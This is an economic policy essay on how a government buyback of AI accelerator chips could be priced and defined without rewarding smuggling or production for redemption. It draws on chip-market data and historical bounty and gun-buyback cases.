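# Buyback prices as an incentive to smuggle or produce AI chips for redemption

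## What a chip buyback would be for, and how its price could work against it

A chip buyback would pay owners to hand in computer chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), which the authorities would then destroy or take out of private control. It would aim to reduce the computing power that people can secretly use for AI. The idea is one of a range of proposals for slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI. Supporters of these proposals fear that systems far more capable than people would escape human control or give their owners too much power.

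The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Phones and laptops don't contain comparable chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most accelerators. They are commonly counted in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in which one Nvidia H100 counts as 1 and a processor twice as fast counts as 2. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

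### Who holds the chips

Most accelerators sit in a fairly small number of very large data centers run by cloud companies and AI developers. Analysts cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimate that Nvidia sold around 2 million H200s (the H100's successor) in the United States, and probably another 2 million H100s. Big sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws about 700 watts, and a building with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city.

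The smaller owners include universities, start-ups and companies with a few racks of their own. Others bought their chips from smugglers, who have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, by Scher and colleagues' rough estimate. Many of the chips these buyers hold are unaccounted chips, meaning that the authorities don't know who holds them or where they are.

Controlling only new chips as they leave the factory would miss the old stock, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the world total they make up. That share may be small. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cited an estimate that American output in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million B300s, a newer Nvidia chip considerably more powerful than the H100. A few hundred thousand unmonitored H100s would be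 a tiny fraction of that computing power. Inspectors also cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is, and an owner can avoid remote tracking by declining to install the software update.

How many chips is too many depends on what someone could do with them. The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 required. For each cluster size, the table gives Scher and colleagues' judgments of how long a cluster would need to reach that limit, when domestic authorities could have clusters of that size registered, and how much offering money would help to bring them in.

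| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | Usefulness of storage and payment programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | no rating |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | day 1 | no rating |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | some |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | high |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | high |
| 1 | 32 years | never | no rating |

A government has little need to pay the owner of a 100,000-chip data center to give up its chips, since it can find the building and issue an order. Payment becomes useful for smaller holdings, whose owners are hard to find. These ratings are the drafters' judgments and are not based on any trial of such a program.

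### What people have proposed

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty relies mainly on compulsion. Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Owners could keep their property. A large data center could stay in place and keep running existing AI models under supervision, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the hardware elsewhere and use it remotely. Sets of chips at or below the threshold could stay in private hands as long as nobody combined them into a set above it.

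An appendix to the draft does provide for payment. Governments could buy chips outright and place them in monitored facilities, or offer inducements such as cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips there and kept control of them. They could also buy broken chips, at a lower price, to prevent anyone from repairing them for secret use. Scher and colleagues think such programs could accomplish much of the consolidation within a country. They also mention that the United States could take chips by eminent domain, the power to seize private property for public use, which the Constitution allows only if the owner is compensated. Owners would be paid in that case too, but they could not refuse.

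They reject a system that depends on people coming forward, because some holders will refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. So the money supplements a legal duty and cannot replace it. The draft's timetable suggests that the money would matter for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but the appendix projects that the search for clusters of this size will run into the second year.

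Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes its chip rules in two posts. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side can audit. In the second post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories, buyers and data centers would all have to register and accept inspection, and a buyer who wanted to resell would need further permission. Alexander compares this to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. The inducements he describes are for countries, which would receive a share of computing power and of the wealth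 from AI if they joined, while for owners the plan relies on registration and inspection.

The Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. If 1.5% of the American output that Feith cites for 2026 went missing, that would be about 100,000 B300s, which could pass the draft treaty's training limit in under three hours if someone assembled them in one place. Plan A assumes that a government hides the missing chips for a secret military project. A state with that aim will not sell at any price a buyback would plausibly offer, though the Project estimates that the secret effort would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. A buyback could instead recover missing chips whose holders mostly want money.

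A more drastic proposal, from April 2026, centers on those holders. Governments would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, closing the most advanced factories and getting rid of the accelerators already in use. They would compensate the companies through buyouts and run a buyback for unaccounted chips, possibly at well above market value. The case for a generous price is that someone who holds a smuggled chip has already taken a legal risk to get it, and can go on using it or sell it quietly. If the factories did close, the remaining chips would also become scarcer and more valuable to keep.

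However, a generous price also gives people who have no chip a reason to get one and redeem it.

### Four responses to a payment

A redemption is the surrender of one chip for one payment. A buyback program is meant to get holders to redeem chips they already own and would otherwise have kept hidden. They will do so once the payment reaches the price floor, the lowest sum at which a holder would rather surrender a chip than use it or sell it to someone else.

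Traders abroad can also take up the offer. If a buyback pays more than chips cost in another country, traders can profit by carrying them across the border, which is cross-border arbitrage. Whether this does harm depends on where the chips came from. If an unaccounted chip from an overseas warehouse is shredded, there is one fewer in the world, even if the country that paid for it gains little. But if a dealer buys a new chip in order to redeem it, the buyback doesn't reduce the existing stock of unaccounted chips, and the smuggling route that brought the chip in will still exist after the buyback closes.

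Manufacturers can respond too. Production for redemption means making chips, or things that pass as chips under the rules, to sell to the program. The government then buys and destroys objects that exist only because it offered to pay for them. This wastes money, and at worst it also funds factory capacity that outlasts the program. Economists call this a cobra effect, after a much-repeated story about a bounty on snakes. To prevent it, the payment must not exceed a price ceiling, the highest payment at which nobody profits by obtaining or making another chip to redeem. That ceiling may not be above the floor.

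Finally, people can hoard chips, acquiring them before the buyback opens if they hear a credible rumor of it, and holding on to them afterward if the price is rising. Hoarding can leave more chips with unknown owners than before anyone mentioned a buyback, and the chips stay there if the legislature rejects the program. The usual defense is to accept only chips made or acquired by a cut-off date.

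How much a buyback could encourage smuggling or new production depends on the surrounding policy. The April 2026 proposal would close the factories, so nobody could make new accelerators for redemption, though stocks would remain in warehouses and in countries outside the agreement. The draft treaty and Plan A both let production continue under inspection. The risk there is that chips are diverted between the factory and the registered buyer, and a buyback that accepted chips without checking where they came from would provide a way to sell them.

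Payment is most useful where officials know least. If they have a chip's serial number and sales record, they can tell whether it is old or new and refuse to pay for new ones, but they could probably have found a recorded chip without paying. Payment may be the only way to bring in an unaccounted-for chip, and officials then have only the seller's word for its history.

### What counts as success

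Officials running a buyback will know exactly how many chips came in, and will be tempted to report that number as the result. It is a poor measure, because all four responses can raise it. A better one is how much unmonitored computing power disappears for the money spent. Let U₀ be the unmonitored computing power, in H100-equivalents, that would have existed on some later date without the program, let U₁ be the amount that exists on that date with it, and let C be the total cost. The measure is then

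(U₀ − U₁) / C.

In an invented example, one program pays $40,000 each for 10,000 H100s, spending $400 million. Holders unknown to the authorities turned in 2,000 of the chips, and dealers bought the other 8,000 new to redeem them. Leaving aside administration, the program spent $200,000 for each chip it removed from unknown hands. A second program with stricter rules pays the same price but takes in only 4,000 chips, of which 3,000 are old and previously unaccounted for. It spends $160 million, or about $53,000 for each of those 3,000. Judged by the number of chips collected, the second program looks less than half as successful, but it is nearly four times as cost-effective at removing unaccounted-for chips.

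The measure also affects the case for paying large operators. Buying the 2 million H100s that Nvidia probably sold in the United States would cost about $62 billion at 2025 prices. There may be good legal or political reasons to compensate their owners. But if the law would have put most of those chips under inspection anyway, U₀ already excludes them, and the purchase adds very little security. A seller who spends the payment on another unmonitored chip also cancels the gain. A government need not destroy the chips it buys, because moving them to a monitored facility also removes them from the unmonitored stock.

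This measure has two weaknesses. Nobody can observe U₀, because it describes a world without the program and consists largely of hidden chips, so any figure for it will be an estimate with a wide margin of error. The measure also treats a thousand chips spread across a thousand offices the same as a thousand in one basement, although only the second group could be used to finish a banned training run within two weeks. That simplification is tolerable because people can later gather scattered chips into a cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they expect few such chips to escape the count.

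No government or international body has run a buyback of AI chips. The precedents in the draft treaty for giving up hardware come mostly from arms control, such as the warships that naval powers scrapped under the Washington treaty of 1922. In those cases, states retired arsenals they had already declared to one another, so the precedents are little help in predicting how private owners and dealers will respond to an offered price. Evidence on that has to come from programs that paid for other things, such as pests, guns and industrial gases.

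## Working out who profits at a given price

The first gun buyback in the United States, in Baltimore in 1974, paid $50 for any firearm brought to a police station, with no questions asked, and destroyed the guns. It took in about 13,500 firearms for about $660,000, according to *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021). The police commissioner then proposed continuing the program with federal money, but the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a federal agency that funded local policing, refused. It argued that the program would encourage the manufacture of handguns, and that it couldn't work while people could buy a gun for less than $50, because "the profit motive is present" and they would buy guns to sell to the police.

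The agency was predicting what people would do from the prices alone. But Baltimore's price was probably also too low for some gun owners. Ferrazares and colleagues argue that American cities pay too little to shrink the local supply of guns much, and that the guns people hand in tend to be older and in worse condition than average. So $50 probably wasn't enough to attract the owner of a good pistol, even though it was high enough that a dealer might profit by handing in bad ones. A chip buyback that pays a single price could have both problems.

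### The lowest price a holder would take

A holder's price floor is the higher of what the chip will earn if they keep it and what a buyer would pay for it today.

The rental market gives an idea of what a chip earns. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, a chip rented every hour of the year brings in about $24,000. A chip rented 70% of the time, whose owner spends $6,000 a year on power, space and staff, would earn about $21,000 over three years after costs if rents fell by a quarter each year, and about $32,000 if they held steady. These inputs are assumptions, but the difference between the two totals shows how much the floor depends on the holder's guess about future rents.

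Such guesses have been poor. Until late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to drop a lot as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, but rents recovered instead. In early September 2026 they stood at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that used prices can collapse when new supply outpaces demand, as they did for Tesla cars after the company cut its new-car prices. A holder who finds that argument convincing will accept a lower price for a chip.

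The resale price is no easier to estimate. HOBI, an equipment reseller, gives a range of $15,000 to $20,000 for used H100-class chips in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. IntuitionLabs warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) that its used-chip prices do not come from observed sales. Scarcity can make a used chip more expensive than a new one. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s traded for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when the retail price was $25,000 to $40,000.

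The threat of punishment can lower the minimum price a holder will accept. Suppose a holder has an illegal chip worth $20,000 and sees a one-in-five chance of losing it in a raid and paying a $20,000 fine. That risk costs $8,000 on average, so selling the chip for more than $12,000 with a promise not to prosecute is better than keeping it. If the holder doesn't trust the promise, the minimum goes back up.

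Border enforcement has the opposite effect because it makes the chips already inside the country scarcer. Semafor reported that prices for some Nvidia servers in China doubled to nearly $1 million as a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply. Prices have since risen much higher. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, found that Shenzhen dealers quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan for a B300 server in April and over 17 million, or about $2.5 million, by October 10. On November 26 the top price was $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). A B300 server holds eight accelerators, so that is $425,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

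Real sales may happen at lower prices than dealers quote. Caijing followed a middleman who spent nearly two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal, and who met dozens of other middlemen but no owners. The magazine also saw a September 8 contract that priced a server at 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks, when dealers were quoting over 15 million for one in stock. Even the contract price comes to about $190,000 per chip. A government offer of $200,000 per chip in April would have beaten every quote in Caijing's range for that month, but by October the same offer would have been far too low to compete.

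### The cheapest way to get another chip

The price ceiling depends on the cheapest chip that someone could obtain and get the program to accept.

Buying an AI chip is easy in countries without export restrictions. The research group Epoch AI uses a purchase price of $26,000 for a new H100 or H200 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. The marketplace Stoa lists an H100 at $25,860 and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, at $43,860 on its website, *The market behind AI hardware*, though it calls these prices illustrative. In July 2026, another company opened a market for used H100s and the older A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A100s can be very cheap. According to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, one seller asked $60 million for 300 racks of equipment containing 9,600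 A100s, or $6,250 per chip including the other equipment.

Making a chip costs much less than buying one new. TechRadar cites estimates by the investment firm Raymond James that an H100 costs $3,320 to produce and a B200 over $6,000. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the total to memory and $1,100 to advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's estimate excludes research, software and the server around the chip, so a newcomer could not start making B200s for $6,400 each.

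Production costs also change. Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than the B200. At Epoch's central price of $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory alone would raise the production cost per chip to about $7,800.

A manufacturer may give up more than the production cost by redeeming a chip. If customers are waiting to buy every H100 at $26,000, a maker who redeems one for $30,000 loses a sale and gains only $4,000. The production cost is the right figure to subtract from the buyback price if the factory has spare capacity or the government has banned ordinary sales. A government that wants to retire AI chips might well have banned such sales, which would give manufacturers a stronger reason to sell to the buyback.

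### Why no price works alone

Suppose anyone can buy or sell an H100 for $20,000. Holders won't accept less than that from the government, because other buyers will pay it. But if the government pays more than $20,000 plus a small allowance for a dealer's time and transport, dealers can profit by buying chips on the market and redeeming them. Once a factory can make more H100s for $3,320 each and has no better use for them, the highest price that doesn't reward making chips for redemption falls to about $3,320, far below the $20,000 that holders require.

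Officials can set a price that attracts holders without making it profitable to buy chips for redemption only where holders cannot get the market price. The holder who feared a raid would accept $13,000, while a dealer who has to pay $15,000 for a used H100 would lose money by redeeming it for that amount. The $13,000 payment works only if selling the chip privately is about as risky as keeping it, and it does not stop a manufacturer with spare capacity from making chips to redeem. No suitable price exists for B300s in Shenzhen. Caijing reports that a server costs about $550,000 in the United States, or roughly $69,000 per chip. A payment high enough to tempt a holder in Shenzhen would be several times what an American dealer pays.

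If the price needed to attract the intended holders is high enough to make smuggling or producing chips for redemption profitable, the program needs rules about which chips qualify. Officials can then pay that price and refuse many of the claims from smugglers and producers.

### The expected profit from a bad claim

Call a redemption illegitimate if someone bought or made the chip in order to redeem it. Let P be the payment, c the cost of the chip, a the chance that officials accept the claim, and F the penalty if they refuse it. The expected profit is

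aP − c − (1 − a)F.

The claimant receives P with probability a, pays the penalty with probability 1 − a, and pays for the chip either way. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even acceptance rate:

a = (c + F) / (P + F).

Bad claims are profitable on average if officials accept more than a break-even share of them. That share is the cost of the chip plus the penalty, divided by the payment plus the penalty. With a payment of $30,000 and a penalty of $10,000, a manufacturer whose chips cost $7,000 each breaks even when 42.5% of claims pass (17,000 / 40,000). A reseller who buys chips for $27,000 each breaks even when 92.5% pass (37,000 / 40,000).

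The manufacturer seems harder to deter, because officials would have to refuse well over half of its claims, but its chips may be easier to catch because they are new and the factory may have records of them. A reseller can hand in a genuine old H100 with a real sales history. If the rules require only an old, working chip, nearly all of the reseller's claims will pass, and the profit will be close to $3,000 per chip, or $3 million on 1,000 chips.

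The same equation also gives the highest safe payment for a given acceptance rate:

P = (c + (1 − a)F) / a.

For the manufacturer with $7,000 chips, the ceiling is $7,000 if officials accept every claim, $24,000 if they accept half of the bad claims, and $160,000 if they accept a tenth of them. Better checks therefore allow a higher buyback price, but they may also deter the holders the program is meant to reach, if those holders lack paperwork and would rather not answer questions.

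The formula assumes that officials keep a chip when they refuse to pay for it. If they return it and the reseller can sell it for $25,000, the break-even rate drops from 92.5% to 80%, because a failed claim costs much less. The formula also treats each claim separately. If one refusal leads investigators to a dealer's earlier claims, the real penalty is higher than F, especially for dealers with many chips.

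### The same calculation at late-2026 prices

The table below applies the formula to the prices above, keeping the penalty at $10,000. The assumed payments are $30,000 for an H100 or A100; $45,000 for a B200, slightly more than Stoa's price; and $425,000 for a B300, to match the highest price in Shenzhen. The cost of making a B300 is the B200 estimate plus the cost of the extra memory, rounded up to $8,000.

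| Chip and how the claimant gets it | Cost | Payment | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, made | $3,320 | $30,000 | 33% |
| H100, bought used | $15,000–20,000 | $30,000 | 63–75% |
| H100, bought new | $26,000 | $30,000 | 90% |
| A100, bought used | $6,250 | $30,000 | 41% |
| B200, made | $6,400 | $45,000 | 30% |
| B200, bought | $43,860 | $45,000 | 98% |
| B300, made | $8,000 | $425,000 | 4% |
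| B300, bought in the United States | $69,000 | $425,000 | 18% |

A dealer in used H100s has a much wider margin here than the reseller in the first example, who paid $27,000. A dealer would earn $23,750 on each used A100 that officials accepted, but only if the program paid as much for an A100 as for an H100. That is slightly less than the $26,680 a manufacturer would earn on a new H100.

The problem is worst for the B300. At a buyback price of $425,000 per chip, an American buyer who could get the chips to the program would profit even if officials refused four out of five claims. The penalty needed to make that buyer break even would be about $287,000 per chip if officials accepted 50% of claims, and more than $3 million if they accepted 90%. A government could threaten prison instead, but it would still have to catch the claimant.

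A fixed penalty also deters less as prices rise. The contract that Caijing saw required a seller who sold the promised servers to someone else to pay the original buyer 30% of the contract's value. One middleman gave an example of why sellers did it anyway. A seller agrees to supply a server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives the market price is over 13 million. Even after paying the 2.1 million penalty, the seller makes about 3.9 million yuan more than by honoring the contract. The middleman said servers available for immediate sale had reached the market this way. This is one trader's account, but the arithmetic would be the same for a buyback that fixed its fines in advance and raised its payment as the market price rose.

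### How supply responds

The profit formula shows whether someone has a reason to redeem another chip. How many chips they could find depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1%.

In a Macmillan textbook, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok use a gun buyback in Washington, D.C., to show how a buyback can fail to reduce the number of guns people buy. Police there bought over 6,000 guns between August 1999 and December 2000. In Cowen and Tabarrok's simplified version, people in the city buy 1,000 low-quality guns at $84 each before the program starts. The police then offer to buy 5,000. Sellers can draw on a national stock of 200 to 300 million guns, so they supply 6,000 at the same price, with 5,000 going to the police and 1,000 still going to people in the city. People would buy fewer guns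 only if the price rose, and one city's purchases are too small to raise a national price.

Cowen and Tabarrok assume this perfectly elastic supply and do not measure it. They mention one example of the trade they have in mind, in which gun dealers from Reno, Nevada, drove to a buyback in Oakland, California, and sold the police more than 50 low-quality guns.

The textbook also covers a case in which supply responds less strongly to price. Charities were paying to free enslaved people in Sudan, and critics feared that the money would encourage more kidnapping. In the textbook's illustration, the payments raise the price of a slave from $15 to $30. Slave owners buy 600 people instead of 1,000, but traffickers capture 2,200 instead of 1,000, so 1,200 people are enslaved only because of the higher price. The charities free 1,600 people, but the number in captivity falls by only 400, a quarter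 of the number freed.

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for any buyback. Let ε be the elasticity of supply and η the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The share of the program's purchases that reduces what everyone else holds is then about

η / (η + ε).

In the Sudan example, η is 0.4 and ε is 1.2, so the share is 0.4 / 1.6, or a quarter. In the Washington example, ε is infinite, so the share is zero.

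A small chip buyback would be closer to the Washington case. Buying 10,000 B300s would take about 0.15% of 2026 American output, by the estimate Feith cited, too little to affect the world price much. Owners can also put existing chips on the market quickly. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent computing power to those companies, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

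Supply would be less elastic for a program seeking millions of chips, at least at first. Nearly all high-end accelerators go through advanced packaging at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates that TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. If other customers have already booked that capacity, a higher price cannot produce many more chips within a few months. But capacity can grow over longer periods. It was only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so the estimates imply about sevenfold growth in three years. A short program would therefore mostly compete for chips that already exist or are on their way, while one that ran for years could pay for new capacity.

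### Counting what the program removed

An official can work out the effect on the number of chips with a simple identity:

net removal = chips surrendered − chips made because of the program − replacements for chips surrendered.

Suppose a program pays $30,000 each for 10,000 H100s, or $300 million in total. If manufacturers made 3,500 of those chips in order to redeem them, and the owners of another 2,500 used the payment to buy replacements, the program has removed a net 4,000 chips. It spent $75,000 for each of these, two and a half times the advertised price.

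Each extra chip should count only once. If a university sells an old H100 to a dealer who redeems it, and then buys a new one, the new chip counts as a replacement. It should not be counted again as a chip made because of the program, even if the factory would not otherwise have made it.

Net removal can still be higher than the reduction in hidden chips. If the dealer bought the old H100 from a registered data center that didn't replace it, net removal goes up by one chip, but unmonitored computing power doesn't fall.

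Officials will have to estimate both of the numbers they subtract. Cowen and Tabarrok suggest watching the market price. If a program is taking goods away from other buyers, the price should rise, and if the price stays flat, new supply is probably filling the gap. In Sudan, the price seemed to rise when the charities began buying and then fell, which would fit traffickers gradually increasing supply, though the data were unreliable. Chip prices are easier to follow, but a small program's effect on them would be hard to detect when H100 rents can rise 22% in a month without any buyback.

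## Defining what counts as one redeemable chip

Officials running a buyback should first define what a claimant must hand over, because people will bring the cheapest thing that fits the definition. The most famous example is probably false, but others are better documented.

### The Delhi cobras

In the usual telling, British officials in colonial Delhi offered money for each dead cobra because they thought the city had too many. Residents started breeding cobras to collect the money. When the officials noticed, they stopped paying. The breeders then released their snakes, and Delhi had more cobras than before. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) traces the term "cobra effect" to the German economist Horst Siebert, who used it as the title of a 2001 book.

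Le Breton found little evidence for the story. Bibek Debroy, an economist who chaired the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, wrote in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) that he had seen nothing to suggest it happened. The most detailed search is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society rescues snakes and wants people to stop using the term, so it isn't neutral, but it quotes the colonial records at length.

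Those records show a real bounty in Madras, which began in 1872 at two annas for each venomous snake. The number of snakes killed rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873. That May, after paying out £15,728 in a year, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper then mentioned an allegation that people had been breeding cobras for the money, but added that the region had so much scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

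Officials still came to believe the rumor that people bred snakes for the reward. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, though it cited no case. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice. The society's secretary called breeding for the reward "highly improbable" and said that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumor came from people who collected snake eggs in the forest and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and qualified for payment. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, who headed the India Office's medical board, argued that breeding would never be profitable because snakes grow so slowly.

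Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Someone may still have bred a few cobras without leaving a record, but the story isn't evidence that bounties cause large-scale production. Fayrer's objection is more useful because he compared the reward with the cost of producing another snake, as the profit formula does for chips.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

Rats are much cheaper to breed. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi began paying for dead rats because they feared that rats would bring plague from southern China. The historian Michael Vann came across the campaign in the French colonial archives, in a file of about a hundred forms listing each day's kills. He told the podcast Freakonomics that the total for June 12 was 20,114.

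Hanoi's authorities didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked people to bring only the tails and paid about a cent for each, according to Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018). After about three months, they noticed live rats without tails, and then found that people in villages outside the city were farming rats. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini's interview with Vann, adds that smugglers were bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the French name for northern Vietnam.

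If the authorities had insisted on whole carcasses, nobody could have cut off a tail, released the rat and been paid for it. But people could still have bred rats or brought them from elsewhere, then handed in the carcasses. Vann doesn't estimate in these interviews how many of the tails came from farms. Debroy writes that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with, but he gives no count.

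A chip buyback could make the same mistake if it paid for proof that a chip had been destroyed rather than for the chip itself. An owner might send in a serial-number plate, a photograph, or a recycler's certificate that the chip had been shredded. Certificates would be convenient for owners with thousands of chips, but an owner could pay a recycler for a false one. Officials should either collect the hardware or watch its destruction.

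### Pig tails at Fort Benning

In June 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, began paying hunters $25 for the tail of each wild pig they killed there, and it raised the payment to $40 the following January. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, used cameras to estimate the number of pigs in two parts of the base between July 2007 and February 2008. Hunters reported killing 1,138 pigs across the base, at a cost of $57,296 including traps and bait. Over the same months, pig density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 per square kilometer in the southern area and from 1.58 to 1.95 in the northern area, though the northern change was within the margin of error.

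Ditchkoff and colleagues found no sign that anyone bred pigs for the bounty, though this case is often told as another cobra effect. They think the population grew because a drought was ending, acorns were plentiful, and the program had scattered 70 tons of corn and kitchen waste as bait. Hunters also shot many large males, whose deaths do little to slow breeding. Before the bounty, hunters killed an average of 939 pigs a year, so the base probably paid for many kills that would have happened anyway.

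Some of the tails may have come from other pigs. A meat processor near the base told Freakonomics that people had asked him for tails, and a taxidermist said a friend with a pig farm had received similar requests. A piglet cost $5 or $10. Holtfreter, who ran the camera surveys, doubted some of the hunters' reports, including one of 30 pigs killed on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. But the base's wildlife staff had no record of fraud, and most of the people interviewed thought cheating was rare. A tail doesn't show where a pig lived, so nobody could check afterward.

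### Printed guns in Utica and Houston

In August 2022 the New York attorney general's office held a gun buyback in Utica. It accepted working and non-working firearms and paid extra for "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers. Hill (2022) reports in *Seller exploits gun-buyback loophole with help of 3D printer* that a man from West Virginia brought 60 auto sears he had made on a 3D printer. An auto sear is a small part that converts a gun to fully automatic fire. It can't fire a bullet itself, but US law treats it as a machine gun, as the City of Houston (2022) explained in its own buyback rules. The man received $21,000 in gift cards, or $350 for each part, including a $100 premium for the missing serial number.

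The next day the office announced that it had collected 296 firearms, including 177 ghost guns. 100 Percent Bronx reposted the press release as *Attorney General James Announces 296 Guns Turned in at Utica Gun Buyback* (2022). The totals probably included the sears. If so, one man with a printer supplied a fifth of the firearms and a third of the ghost guns.

The premium was meant to attract guns that the police couldn't trace, but homemade parts don't have serial numbers either. The organizers of a chip buyback might be tempted to offer a similar premium, since unaccounted-for chips are the ones they most want to collect. If they paid more for chips without a readable serial number, owners of recorded chips would have a reason to scratch the serial numbers off.

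A month before the Utica event, Houston paid $50 to $200 per gun at its first buyback, with $50 for guns that didn't work. One man brought 62 printed guns and received $50 for each, or $3,100 in all, according to FOX 26's *Man claims to have sold dozens of 'ghost guns' at Houston gun buyback event*. He said they cost him about $3 each to make. Mayor Sylvester Turner, who saw him bring them in, said the city paid because it "had not said we weren't going to."

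Both governments changed their rules within weeks. New York required any 3D-printed gun to be able to fire more than once, which excluded loose auto sears, and gave staff more freedom to decide what an item was worth. Houston published written definitions of each type of firearm, let staff reject items, and required anyone with more than 25 guns in a vehicle to make separate arrangements. It also stopped accepting privately made guns. Turner said the city was "not trying to incentivize people to privately manufacture guns", according to North Channel Star's *Over 1200 guns turned in at second Buyback event*.

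Houston's stricter rules don't seem to have kept many people away. The second event took in over 1,200 guns, compared with 845 at the first, though better organization may explain some of the increase. One drawback of the ban was that the city would no longer pay anyone to give up homemade guns, which Turner himself had called "just as deadly" as others.

Both sellers said they mainly wanted to show that buybacks were foolish, so their cases are good evidence of what the rules allowed but weaker evidence of how many people would exploit them for money. The Houston man made about $2,900, and someone who found an equally good trick in a chip buyback could make that much or more on a single item.

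### Paying per item, per working item or by performance

Making an AI accelerator takes an advanced factory, so most people looking for a cheap way to claim the buyback price would bring something broken, obsolete or mislabeled.

If the program pays for any accelerator in any condition, the cheapest chip to turn in is a broken one. Data centers discard failed boards, and factories produce some chips that never work. Paying less for broken chips, as the draft treaty would, may not be enough. Houston paid $50 for each printed gun, the same as for guns that didn't work, and this was about 17 times what the printed guns cost to make. The payment for a broken chip would have to be close to its scrap value.

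Requiring the chip to work rules out dead boards, but owners could still redeem the oldest accelerators that run. A program could prevent this by paying a fixed rate per H100-equivalent of computing power. The table compares the two methods, using the prices given earlier for data center chips and the launch price of the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 that can also run AI models. The computing power figures are Nvidia's published ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is about 989 trillion operations a second. The last two columns show what a claimant would gain by buying the item and redeeming it.

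| Working item | Cost | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent | Gain at $30,000 per item | Gain at $30,000 per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, new | $1,599 | 0.17 | $9,600 | $28,400 | $3,400 |
| A100, used | $6,250 | 0.32 | $19,800 | $23,750 | $3,200 |
| H100, used | $15,000–20,000 | 1 | $15,000–20,000 | $10,000–15,000 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100, new | $26,000 | 1 | $26,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
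| B200, new | $43,860 | 2.27 | $19,300 | loss of $13,860 | $24,400 |

If the program paid $30,000 per item, claimants would gain most by bringing in gaming cards, and the program would spend about $180,000 for each H100-equivalent it removed that way. Removing the same computing power in A100s would cost about $95,000. Owners of B200s would keep them or sell them elsewhere, so the program would miss the most powerful chips.

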